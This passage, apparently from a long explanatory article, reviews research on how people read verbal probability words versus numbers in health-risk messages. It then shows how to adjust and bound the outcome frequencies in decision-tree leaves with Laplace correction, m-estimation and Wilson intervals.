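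Andreadis and colleagues are more pessimistic about the health studies. Some people in those studies put "rare" as high as 80% and others put "common" as low as 10%, so they conclude that we can't be sure patients will think a "common" outcome more likely than a "rare" one. This doesn't follow from the ranges alone. A person who puts "rare" at 60% may well put "common" at 90%, and the overlap would then come entirely from differences between people. The quiz results suggest that few readers would reverse two words so far apart in meaning. But the order helps only readers who see both words, and a patient who gets a single sentence about heart disease has nothing to compare "unlikely" with.

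Reviewers also disagree about how much interpretations vary. Mosteller and Youtz described the variation as modest for most expressions and thought the words might be suitable for an agreed code. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review, identified five terms that lay people and health professionals interpreted reliably. Andreadis and colleagues call the interpretations extremely variable. Much of this disagreement reflects the difference between group averages and individual interpretations. If half of a large group reads "unlikely" as 5% and the other half as 35%, the average will be close to 20% every time, and the word will look stable in a review of averages. Patients use a prediction tool one at a time, so the spread between individuals matters more.

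Even the averages differ between studies, and Vogel and colleagues found the differences statistically significant for 29 of their 35 phrases. This may be partly because the studies asked different people in different ways. About half used students, only one asked patients, and half gave no context for the phrases.

Age and nationality seem to matter little among English speakers. Kucharski found that, all else being equal, an American's estimate was about 1.03 times a Briton's, so a Briton's 20% would be an American's 20.6%. Estimates from participants aged 55 to 64 were about 0.97 times those from participants aged 35 to 44. Estimates showed some trend with education, but its effect is harder to judge from this quiz because, as Thimons notes, the volunteers were highly educated. Many of the health studies did not record education, so Andreadis and colleagues could not say whether it changes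 how patients read the words.

People agree on the middle and the ends of the scale. At least 80% of quiz participants put "about even" at exactly 50%. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, points out that this reading depends on having two outcomes. In a raffle where everybody holds one ticket, each player has an even chance of winning, but that chance is far below 50%.

### Readers expect others to agree with them

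People could allow for this disagreement if they knew about it, but they mostly don't. According to Teigen, individual readings vary more widely than most people seem to realize. Vogel and colleagues say most people don't notice that the words are ambiguous. Kent's colleagues, for example, all approved "serious possibility" without realizing that they understood it differently.

Far fewer studies support this claim than support the disagreement. Teigen cites two, and Vogel and colleagues cite one of the same two, a 1988 paper by Brun and Teigen. The claim is plausible, however, because ordinary conversation seldom exposes the disagreement. For example, a doctor may say "you are unlikely to develop heart disease" and mean 5%, while the patient nods and thinks of 25%. Neither has a reason to ask what the other meant, because the word seems clear to both.

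### Why "possible" is so unstable

Mosteller and Youtz found that the averages for most expressions were similar across very different groups, but that "possible" had distinctly different meanings for different people. In the quiz, "could happen", "might happen" and "may happen" all had a median of 40%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 15% or 20% up to 60%. Answers for "realistic possibility" varied more, with a median of 60% and a middle 80% running from 25% to 80%, although British officials define the phrase as 40% to 50%.

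Claude's analysis of the quiz found that most people read "realistic possibility" as about 60%, while a sizeable minority put it below 30%, as if it were a caveat. One likely reason for the split is that "possible" has two uses. It can mean only that an event is not ruled out, which is true at 1% and at 99%, or it can suggest a real prospect, perhaps close to even. Readers with the first use in mind may settle on a low number, since people rarely call a probable event possible, while those with the second in mind will go much higher. An adjective such as "realistic" doesn't settle which use the writer intended.

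The averages for "common" ranged from 34% to 71% across health studies, a wider spread than for "possible". But "possible" is probably more tempting to a cautious writer, because it is never false. "It is possible that you will develop heart disease" is true of the man, the woman and nearly everybody else, but the man and the woman could read it differently, one thinking of a 15% risk and the other of 60%. Teigen notes that the word is more useful in an ordered list, between "likely" and "unlikely", where its position limits what it can mean.

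### From one language to another

A tool that works in several languages needs more than dictionary translations of its probability words. For *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) recruited 50 native speakers each of Arabic, English, French, German and Mandarin. In one task, participants read a phrase and coloured part of a grid of 100 tiles orange, so that the chance of drawing an orange tile matched the phrase. In the other, they saw a partly orange grid and chose the phrase that best described it. The tasks were set in a game with a prize but no illness or other danger, which kept different attitudes to such risks from affecting the answers.

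The phrases did not match one to one between languages, and several translations had values significantly above or below those of the English originals. For a grid showing a 40% chance, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 available phrases and Mandarin speakers used seven. For chances above 80%, speakers of all five languages chose similar words.

Some of these differences probably come from the translations. The French and German versions of "likely" were *possible* and *möglich*, which ordinarily mean "possible", so it is hardly surprising that people interpreted them differently from the English word. Mosteller and Youtz had reviewed studies in which translation had only mild effects. Both results can hold if the effect depends largely on which word the translator picks. For "unlikely", the French version was *invraisemblable*, which is closer to "implausible". A patient who read that heart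 disease was *invraisemblable* might well understand the risk differently from one who read *peu probable*, or "not very probable". It is safest to ask speakers of each language again how they interpret the words.

People also matched phrases to more extreme values when they read a phrase and coloured in a grid than when they saw a grid and chose a phrase. For instance, someone might describe an 80% grid as "highly likely", while others who read "highly likely" colour in 90 tiles. A writer who relies on intuition may therefore sound more certain than intended. By contrast, readers take the IPCC's terms as less extreme than intended, presumably because the official ranges are more extreme than everyday usage.

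### What the reader already believes about the event

A single reader can also take the same word differently in different sentences. One reason is the reader's belief about the event's base rate. "Some snow is likely" suggests a higher probability in January than in October.

*Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports two experiments. In the first, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the second, students interpreted forecasts in pairs of similar scenarios, where a separate group had already judged one event more probable than the other. Higher base rates led to higher readings of neutral words such as "possible" and of words above neutral such as "usually". Readings of words below neutral, such as "rarely", changed much less. In the second experiment, the students' answers resembled an average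 of the word's own meaning and the base rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader takes "possible" to mean 43% and gives equal weight to the word and to their own belief about how common heart disease is. If they believe that one person in ten gets it, they will read "it is possible that you will develop heart disease" as (43 + 10) / 2, or about 27%. If they believe that half of all people get it, they will read the same sentence as about 47%. Interpretations of "possible" may vary so much partly because people interpret a vague word using what they already believe.

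This effect should be fairly small for "you are unlikely to develop heart disease", since "unlikely" is below neutral. The reader who thinks heart disease affects half of all people may read it slightly higher than the other reader, but not by 20 points. The effect is larger for the opposite message, "you are likely to develop heart disease", which a patient who thinks the disease is rare could take much too lightly.

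Numbers reduce this problem but do not remove it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the event seemed on scales without numbers. The context still changed the answers. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes a similar experiment about the chance of catching malaria on a trip to Honolulu or Calcutta. People who thought the destination was Honolulu chose phrases such as "quite unlikely". When participants later recalled the numerical probability, those who had read about Calcutta remembered a higher one.

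### How serious the event is

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, had students estimate the probability a doctor had in mind when using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. The students' estimates for the same phrase changed with how common they thought the condition was and how severe it seemed. Context also had strong effects that neither factor explained.

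The pooled health studies suggest that an event's severity has a small effect on how people read probability words. On average, people read "rare" as 14.1% for a mild event and 10.1% for a severe one. For "common", the averages were 50.5% and 43.1%. Each average comes from only three studies, and the 95% intervals overlap, widely for "rare" and barely for "common". Severity also made little difference to how often people misread the official European terms.

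The lower readings for severe events may reflect how rare those events are rather than how severe they are. Most people know that serious side effects are less common than headaches, so they could be adjusting for the base rate. Separating the two explanations requires events that are equally common but differ in severity, or a statistical correction for how common people think the events are.

If readers interpret "unlikely" the way they interpret "rare", they might take "you are unlikely to develop heart disease" to mean about 16%, and the same sentence about a mild complaint to mean 20%. Two ordinary readers of either sentence differ by much more than that, so a designer has little reason to correct for the difference by choosing different words for serious and minor illnesses.

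### Which outcome the phrase draws attention to

"There is a small chance that you will develop heart disease" and "you are unlikely to develop heart disease" could both describe a 5% risk. Teigen calls such phrases directional. The first draws attention to getting the disease and leads naturally to "so you should watch your blood pressure", while the second draws attention to not getting it and leads to "so you need not worry".

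"It is possible" and "it is not certain" may express similar probabilities, but they differ in direction because they lead readers to think about opposite outcomes. Negative phrases can also be inexact. In one study that Teigen cites, people translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%.

Readers also don't place seemingly opposite phrases at equal distances from 50%. Lichtenstein and Newman, in *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), collected readings of 41 words and phrases from 188 people. "Quite likely" averaged 79%, so a true opposite would have been 21%, but "quite unlikely" averaged 11%. Reagan and colleagues found that positive phrases generally lie closer to 50% than the corresponding negative ones, except for phrases that use the word "chance". Mosteller and Youtz's rule for negations allows for this asymmetry by giving the negative phrase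 half the difference between the positive phrase and 100%, which for "quite unlikely" is half of 21%, or 10.5%.

This matters when a writer restates a risk as the chance of avoiding it. Based on the averages from the health studies, "you are unlikely to develop heart disease" suggests a risk of 18%, while "you are likely to stay free of heart disease" suggests a 72% chance of staying healthy, or a 28% risk. The two sentences are equivalent on a symmetrical scale such as ICD 203, but the second would leave patients with a higher estimate of their risk, even though it sounds more reassuring. These averages come from people who judged each word separately, so the gap might shrink if the same reader saw both versions.

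The difference between "likely" and "certain" is subtler. In research that Teigen reviews, words such as "likely" and "chance" mostly described frequencies and other features of the world, while "sure", "confident" and "certain" mostly described what somebody knows. People might say "I am 70% certain" that a runner would win a race but "it is 60% certain" about the same result. "We are fairly certain that you will stay healthy" is therefore a poor substitute for "you are unlikely to develop heart disease". A reader may take the first phrase as a statement about how good the evidence is, which for the woman of 70 consists of 19 records.

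### Tact

Doctors sometimes choose a weaker word to soften bad news. They may say a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and "probably" malignant when they are practically certain. Teigen reports that patients often recognise such understatements but can be misled if they take the words literally.

In the pooled health studies, people take "possible" to mean 43% on average and "probable" 70%. If a doctor says "possibly" to soften "probably", a patient who takes the word at face value could underestimate the danger by 27 points. A patient who suspects tact where there is none might instead hear "you are unlikely to develop heart disease" as a kind way of saying that it could easily happen, and raise the estimate from 18% to 40%. A program that picks its words by a fixed rule does not soften anything, but patients who get the sentence from a doctor may not know that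 a program wrote it.

Tact could also hide part of the effect of severity. Readers should take a probability word to mean a lower number if they know that severe events are rarer, but a higher one if they think the doctor is being tactful. If they do both, the net change would be small even if each effect were substantial. The pooled figures cannot show whether this happens.

### "People like you"

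A leaf describes people who share several features with the patient, so a program can describe something either as common or as common "in people like you". *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (Vromans, Pauws and colleagues, 2020) tested this difference on 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors. The participants imagined having advanced colon cancer and read about four side effects of chemotherapy. Two of the descriptions were general, and the other two mentioned men or women "like you", in the participant's own age group and with the same stage of cancer. Half of the participants saw only words, and the other half also saw a frequency.

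The participants then estimated the probability that they themselves would experience each side effect. Their average answers were:

| Wording | People in general | People like you |
|---|---|---|
| "Common" | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| "Very common" | 71.0% | 78.9% |
| "Common", with "10 out of 100" | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| "Very common", with "40 out of 100" | 53.5% | 54.0% |

The phrase "like you" raised people's estimates by five to eight points when the risk was given in words alone, but the difference disappeared when a frequency appeared next to the word. The intended risks were 10% and 40%, so the more personal sentence also made people's estimates less accurate.

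The effect is not very robust. When participants rated each side effect's likelihood on a six-point scale instead of giving a percentage, "like you" made no significant difference. The overall effect on the percentages also disappeared once Vromans and colleagues accounted for people's skill with numbers and their experience of the side effects, although the contrast between words alone and words with numbers remained.

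People probably based their percentages on past experience as well as on the words they read. Even those who saw "10 out of 100" put their own risk at about 34% on average. Many participants had been through cancer treatment, and 80% of the group that saw only words had already experienced fatigue, one of the four side effects.

Nobody in this experiment read a word for a low probability, so it is unclear how readers would interpret "people like you are unlikely to develop heart disease". Participants who saw only words rated the personal risks as slightly less uncertain (2.6 instead of 2.9 out of 6 for "common" side effects). Vromans and colleagues suggest that these risks seemed more certain because participants had estimated them as higher. With "unlikely", the personal wording might also raise the estimate, or it might make readers surer that they belong to the safe majority and so lower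 the estimate. That extra certainty would be misplaced for the woman of 70, because the group most like her is only the 19 people in her leaf.

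## Should a number replace the word or stand beside it?

A program that estimates a 5% risk of heart disease could tell the patient "very unlikely", "5%" or "very unlikely (5%)". Doctors facing a similar choice mostly use words. Andreadis and colleagues cite one survey in which about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family doctors used numbers or graphs to describe cardiovascular risk in 27% of visits.

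### The case for words

Probability words are openly imprecise. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that many organisations prefer them for this reason, and that some people fear numbers would give an "illusion of rigor". A doctor with only a rough idea of a patient's chances can honestly say "unlikely" but would have to invent the precision in "17%". But numbers can be openly imprecise too, as in "about 20%" or "10% to 30%", and the range also shows how imprecise the estimate is, which "unlikely" does not.

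The fear of false rigour applies more to expert judgements than to model predictions. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts objected at first, especially to percentages, because readers might think somebody had calculated or measured the figures. According to the member of the unit who ran the trial, the analysts got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them. A decision tree's figure is calculated from records, but a figure based on 19 records can still look more reliable than it is.

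Words can also give the gist. A patient may not know whether 5% is a lot, and "very unlikely" makes clear that it isn't. But patients often take a different gist from the one the writer intended, as with "common" on European drug labels. A word can also imply advice. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its success was described as "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

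People with low numeracy, meaning weak skills with numbers, seem less comfortable with numerical risks, as Andreadis and colleagues acknowledge, which is another argument for using words. But they also have more trouble with official verbal scales. Wintle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and how closely people's interpretations matched the intended ranges. Participants had to answer in percentages, so the result may partly reflect their skill with percentages. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a verbal scale protects people who struggle with numbers.

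*Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions Using a Co-Learning Approach* (Fleiner and Vennekens, 2024) quotes the view that words may be ideal in most everyday situations because they let conversation flow. This is a good reason for friends to say "it'll probably rain" without stopping to estimate a percentage. That reason is weaker for a sentence on a screen, where the program already has the number and the patient can take time to read it.

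### The case for numbers

Numbers are easier to compare than words. If one drug gives 2% of patients a headache and another gives 8%, a European label calls headaches "common" for both, although the second drug causes four times as many. A patient choosing between the drugs would need the numbers. A finer scale of words could separate 2% from 8%, but readers would then have to remember more words and tell them apart.

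Numbers can also be combined by multiplying them, but there is no such rule for combining "unlikely" with "unlikely". If a patient has a 20% chance of needing an operation, and one operation in ten leads to a complication, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) asked people to work out averages and products of probabilities given as either numbers or words. People with better numeracy gave more accurate and more consistent answers when they received numbers, but not when they received words, which suggests that many did not translate the words into numbers and calculate. Fleiner and Vennekens describe what people do with probability words as guesswork. They also cite an experiment in which people who heard two advisers call an event "likely" concluded that it was "very likely".

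That conclusion is sometimes right. Suppose an event starts out at even odds, and each adviser has separate evidence that alone would raise its probability to 70%. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise it to about 84%. But if both advisers rely on the same evidence, the second opinion adds nothing. A patient might consult two tools trained on the same Busselton records, read "unlikely" twice and conclude "very unlikely" without good reason.

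Finally, numbers let people check predictions against outcomes. If a tool gives 1,000 people a 5% risk, about 50 of them should fall ill. "Unlikely" on the IPCC's scale would fit either 50 cases or 300. A developer could record the numbers for checking and show patients only the words, but then patients, doctors and journalists outside the company could check very little.

### A range in brackets

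Writers can keep the words and print each word's official range beside it. Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from IPCC reports, such as a prediction that heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent. In one of their studies, participants saw the sentences with no guidance, with access to the IPCC's table of definitions, or with the range printed next to each word. Wintle and colleagues report that 21% of participants' best estimates fell within the official ranges without guidance, 19% with the table and 30% with the printed ranges.

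Budescu and colleagues also compared the table with printed ranges in the international survey that Ho and colleagues later used to build their own scale. Agreement averaged 27% with the table and 40% with the printed ranges. Participants opened the table only about one time in eight, so having it probably made little difference to most of them.

Even 40% is low for people who had the answer in front of them. It is low partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap and some are far from ordinary usage. Notation also affects how readers interpret a range. In research that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers' estimates stayed closer to the middle of the scale when a range was written as "< 33%" than when it showed both ends, as in "0–33%".

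Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203, whose ranges do not overlap. Their 924 participants, more than half of them from Australia, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. Each statement contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats: the word alone, the word with a link to the table, the word with a pop-up that showed its range when they moved the mouse over it, or the word with its range in brackets.

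The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official 5% to 20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
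| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because fewer than half of the participants ever used them. Those who opened the linked table did so for an average of only two of the eight statements. Among people who used the aids at all, overlap was 44% with the table and 49% with the pop-up, well below the 66% for brackets. A designer therefore can't rely on a legend or a help icon to tell patients what "unlikely" means.

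The jump from 32% to 66% probably exaggerates how much better people understood the words. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 70% is within the official range of 55% to 80% but scores 10/25, or 40%, while a reader who copies the range from the brackets scores 100%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed the same answers with a measure that does not penalise narrow ranges. Agreement rose in every format, and the advantage of the brackets remained. The best estimates, which also avoid this problem, improved by 23 percentage points.

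Brackets create another problem for a prediction tool. If the man of 50 reads that he is "unlikely (0–33%)" to develop heart disease, he may reasonably think that his own risk could be as high as 33%, when the top of his interval is 6%. The bracketed range defines the word and is not based on the evidence about him. The program could print 5% instead.

### The range without the word

None of these experiments shows whether the word adds anything when the range is given. A 2021 experiment with 1,202 Canadians and Americans tested this on NATO's scale, where "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Participants first saw the scale and then read an analyst's forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast contained a word, a word with its range, or only the range.

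| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% |
| Range alone | 69% | 75% |

The small differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant, so the word neither helped nor did noticeable harm. (The overlap figures are not comparable with those of Wintle and colleagues, because this experiment did not penalise narrow ranges.)

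People who saw only a word did badly. Their median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had seen the scale moments earlier. About 37% of them gave a best estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw a word and a range and 6% of those who saw only a range. Some 11% answered about 50% and gave nearly identical lowest and highest estimates. The researchers suspect that these people have trouble translating any probability word into a number.

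The wording of the forecast may have contributed to this. It said it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, and a hurried reader could have taken 50% from "half". The kind of participant may matter too. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), people from the same online panel company read "unlikely" as 48% on average, even though the sentence didn't contain "half". Wintle and colleagues' volunteers read it as 22% without context, close to the results of the health studies and Kucharski's quiz. Paid panel members may have answered more carelessly. The disadvantage of words is therefore probably smaller for attentive readers, but Wintle and colleagues found it among their volunteers too.

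### Side effects in words and numbers

Trials on drug side effects are closer to the heart-disease example, because they ask people about their own health and mostly involve low probabilities. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that people thought side effects were more likely when the probability was given in words rather than numbers.

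Patients can estimate much higher probabilities from words than from the equivalent numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review from October 2026, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). Patients who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability at 34.2% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 8.1%. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Participants in two web experiments, one with 148 people and one with 137, also gave higher estimates with words.

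The numbers reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. With the number, the average estimate for "rare" was 2.1%, still more than 20 times the official upper limit, though a few careless answers could account for that. The average with the word was almost nine times as high.

In the cancer experiment by Vromans and colleagues, adding frequencies to the words also lowered people's estimates, and it helped more for low probabilities. But every participant saw a word, so the experiment did not test whether the number alone would have worked better.

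A trial by Knapp and colleagues, included in a review by Andreadis and colleagues, suggests that a number might work better alone than beside a word. The 339 participants were users of a cancer information website. Some saw a word with a numerical limit, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others saw only the limit. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that also saw the words overestimated them far more, and its answers varied more.

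This seems to contradict the experiment with NATO's scale, where the word did no harm. The results probably differ because NATO's ranges are fairly close to ordinary usage, unlike the drug labels. Most people would accept 60% to 90% as a meaning of "likely", but "common" suggests far more than "up to 1 in 10" to an ordinary reader, who may settle on a figure somewhere in between. By this reasoning, "very unlikely (5%)" should be safe because the words and the number roughly agree, while "unlikely (5%)" is riskier.

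Exact figures may also work better than ranges. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 134 people estimated the chance of side effects from tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. Exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates than ranges did for two of the four side effects and for the chance of having any side effect. This is another reason to print a patient's own figure instead of the range that defines a word.

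### Percentages or counts?

The same risk can be written as "5%", "5 in 100" or "1 in 20". Many guides recommend counts. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a June 2026 article on the risk of broken bones, says that statements such as "5 out of 100 people like you" are consistently easier to understand than percentages. One reason it gives is that a count specifies the reference class, whereas "a 5% risk" leaves the reader to guess "5% of what?" But "5% of people like you" specifies the class just as well.

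The article also points out that even children can solve Bayesian problems with counts when they fail with percentages. An example is working out how likely a disease is after a positive test, given how common the disease is and how often the test is wrong. Counts help there because the reader has to combine several numbers about the same people, so the finding is weak evidence that counts would help a reader who only has to understand one number.

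The evidence is mixed on whether to present a single probability as a percentage or as a count, such as a number per 1,000. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 99 articles on how well people find, remember, compare and calculate with single probabilities, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to prefer either format. Among the more credible experiments, one found that people identified percentages in a table more easily than counts per 1,000. Another favoured percentages for finding or remembering a figure, a third slightly favoured counts, and a fourth found no difference.

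The case against "1 in X" counts is clearer. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025), an editorial on the same review project, reports that "1 in 100" seems more probable to people than "1%". Risks written as "1 in X" are also hard to compare with other risks, presumably because a larger second number means a smaller risk. A patient who glances at "1 in 25" and "1 in 50" may easily think the second is worse.

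Recent trials have not settled whether counts or percentages make a risk seem larger. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (January 2026), participants in three of four scenarios judged side effects more likely when they read frequencies rather than percentages. *From numerical to empathy* (October 2025) found the opposite for small probabilities when the count was out of 100. Estimates were 13.8 points higher with "X%" than with "X in 100". They were highest with "1 in X", 23.7 points above "X in 100". Treating "1 in 20" and "5 in 100" as the same format may explain some of the conflicting results.

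The January 2026 experiment also used an answer scale that was too coarse for two of its stated risks. These were 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, so anyone who did not choose zero overestimated the risk at least tenfold.

A heart-disease tool could reasonably use either "5%" or "5 in 100", but should avoid "1 in 20". It should also use the same denominator for every risk it shows, because Ancker and colleagues found fairly good evidence that people calculate better when denominators match.

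### When the prediction turns out wrong

A patient who is told that heart disease is "unlikely" and then develops it may blame the prediction tool. In earlier experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, people trusted a forecaster more after an improbable event occurred if the forecast had been "20%" rather than "unlikely". But the researchers tested only forecasts that turned out wrong.

Collins and Mandel tested forecasts that turned out right as well as ones that turned out wrong. Their 258 participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20% or a 70% chance of doing so. Participants then learned that they had followed the forecast and whether the stock had risen or fallen. They rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much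 they would trust the adviser in future.

When advisers had given a low probability that the stock would rise, those who used numbers were seen as more credible than those who used words if it rose anyway, but less credible if it fell as expected. For high probabilities, the format made no significant difference. A second experiment with 601 participants produced the same pattern.

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the advice people read into a forecast. "The stock is unlikely to rise" sounds like a recommendation not to buy it, while "a 20% chance" of a large gain might sound attractive. The clearer the implied advice, the more credit the adviser gets when it works out and the more blame when it doesn't. In the second experiment, participants did rate the word forecasts as clearer about the recommendation than about the probability, and the numerical forecasts as clearer about the probability.

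If patients react like these imaginary investors, words would increase trust in the heart-disease tool more often than they reduced it. Of 100 people with a 5% risk, about 95 would stay healthy and might feel that "unlikely" had been right. The five who fell ill would feel more misled than if they had read "5%". The tool's estimate would be equally good in all 100 cases, so the extra trust would not reflect better predictions. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts state forecasts as numbers and give any advice separately, with reasons.

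### What speakers and listeners prefer

In several experiments, people on average preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, which Fleiner and Vennekens call the preference paradox. The two preferences are fairly easy to reconcile, because words come more easily to a speaker, sound more polite and are harder to prove wrong, while a listener who has to make a decision benefits from having a number.

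Many patients prefer numbers, but far from all do. Andreadis and colleagues found 12 samples of people who had been asked which format they preferred. In ten of them, between 54% and 95% wanted numbers, alone or with words. In the other two, 53% of parents answering questions about newborn care and 52% of breast cancer patients preferred words. Neither group could choose a combination of the two.

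Six samples did have that choice. The people missing from each row had no preference or gave no usable answer.

| Sample | Words only | Numbers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 307 patients of a family practice | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 43 women in genetic counselling for cancer | 7% | 21% | 52% |
| 109 women at cancer clinics, without the disease | 22% | 50% | 18% |
| 84 women at cancer clinics, with the disease | 18% | 19% | 54% |
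| 294 patients of a maternity unit | 29% | 45% | 26% |
| 210 cancer patients | 28% | 16% | 38% |

Andreadis and colleagues count people who wanted both formats among those who wanted numbers. Counting them among those who wanted words instead gives a majority for words in five of the six samples. The table is therefore stronger evidence against using words alone than for removing them. At most 30% of any sample wanted only words, and at least half wanted only numbers in just one sample.

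Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. They found only weak evidence on patients' preferences and no sign that these are stable and predictable. In the two groups of women at cancer clinics, for example, half of those without the disease wanted only numbers, while more than half of those with it wanted both words and numbers. Preferring a format also doesn't guarantee understanding it, and a patient may like a word precisely because it sounds less alarming than the number.

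Most of the reasons speakers prefer words to numbers don't apply to software. A program can produce a number as easily as a word and has no need to be polite or avoid blame, although the company behind it may still prefer claims that are hard to check. Fleiner and Vennekens suggest that software could adapt to each person, since it can store a probability as a number and still express it in words.

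### One stated probability

Most of the research on agreement measures whether readers recover the number the writer meant. In the IPCC, ICD 203 and NATO experiments, and in the one on cancer treatment, readers did this less well with a word alone than with a word and a number. It is less certain whether the word should stay once a number is given. Adding the word made no difference beside NATO's ranges, but it raised people's estimates on drug labels, where its ordinary meaning conflicted with the number.

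Very few studies have looked at what else adding a word to a single probability might do. In Part 1 of their review, Ancker and colleagues found only six direct comparisons of words and numbers for finding, remembering, comparing, classifying and calculating with probabilities. In one, adding a word to a percentage or a count helped people find or remember the figure. Another found no difference after four months between people who had read a word and people who had read a "1 in X" number. These two results can't show whether "very unlikely (5%)" is easier to remember than "5%".

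In Part 2, Ancker and colleagues found evidence that words change how probable an event seems, but no comparable evidence that words change what people do or intend to do about their health. Many of the studies measured only immediate reactions, so it is unclear whether a patient who reads "5%" makes different decisions from one who reads "very unlikely".

If a tool prints a number, it should probably round it. A large experiment found that people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole percentage and less well with each added decimal place, up to three, so the man's 5.003% should become 5%. Ancker and colleagues also found weak evidence that people answer questions about a probability more accurately when they see a single value rather than a range. A designer has to weigh that against the 70-year-old woman's need to know that her "5%" risk could plausibly be anything from 1% to 25%.

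## What do the training records in a leaf show, and how firmly?

Suppose two leaves of a decision tree both predict "low risk" of heart disease. In the small leaf, 17 of 19 people stayed free of the disease for ten years, and in the large one, 1,359 of 1,519 did. The sizes match the woman's and the man's leaves in the Busselton tree, but the outcomes are invented.

Both training frequencies are 89.5%, which may be too high because CART used the same records to define the leaves.

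### Adding imaginary records

The Laplace correction adds one imaginary record for each possible outcome before computing the share. If k of a leaf's n records had the predicted outcome, and there are two possible outcomes, the corrected frequency is

- (k + 1) / (n + 2).

The correction gives 18/21, or about 86%, for the small leaf and 1,360/1,521, or 89.4%, for the large one. The effect is strongest in tiny leaves. If a leaf had only three records and all three people stayed healthy, the correction would lower its training frequency from 100% to 4/5, or 80%.

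That 80% is more believable than certainty, but it is odd for heart disease. About 90% of the people in the Busselton data stayed healthy, so three healthy people would end up with twice the average risk. The reason is that one imaginary record per outcome amounts to assuming a 50% rate before looking at the data. A variant called m-estimation starts from the base rate b instead and adds m imaginary records:

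- (k + m × b) / (n + m).

With m = 10 and b = 90%, the three healthy people get 12/13, or about 92%, which is slightly better than average and seems about right.

In *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) compared ten methods. For trees they recommended m-estimation and a form of pruning they call curtailment, which skips a group with too few records and uses the frequency of the last group on the path that was large enough. For the woman of 70, this could mean using the frequency among everybody between 65 and 75 with an abnormal cholesterol ratio. Her figure would then be based on more people, but it would no longer depend on how much she drinks.

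With m = 10, the corrected frequency is 89.7% for the small leaf and 89.5% for the large one, so the two are practically equal again. That is reasonable if the program needs a single best estimate for each patient, but it also means that the corrected frequencies don't show which estimate is firmer.

### A range for each leaf

The simplest textbook interval is the frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the small leaf, that runs from 76% to 103%, and the upper end is impossible. Wilson's method avoids this. It keeps every true rate from which the observed share is less than 1.96 standard errors away, with the standard error computed at that rate. With z = 1.96, the interval is the centre plus or minus the margin, where

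- centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²),
- margin = z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

For the small leaf, the centre is (17 + 1.92) / (19 + 3.84), or 82.8%, and the margin is 14.2 points, so the interval runs from about 69% to 97%. For the large leaf, it runs from 88% to 91%. Wilson's formula in effect adds almost four imaginary records, half of them with each outcome. This puts the centre for the small leaf below 89.5%, just as the Laplace correction lowers the frequency.

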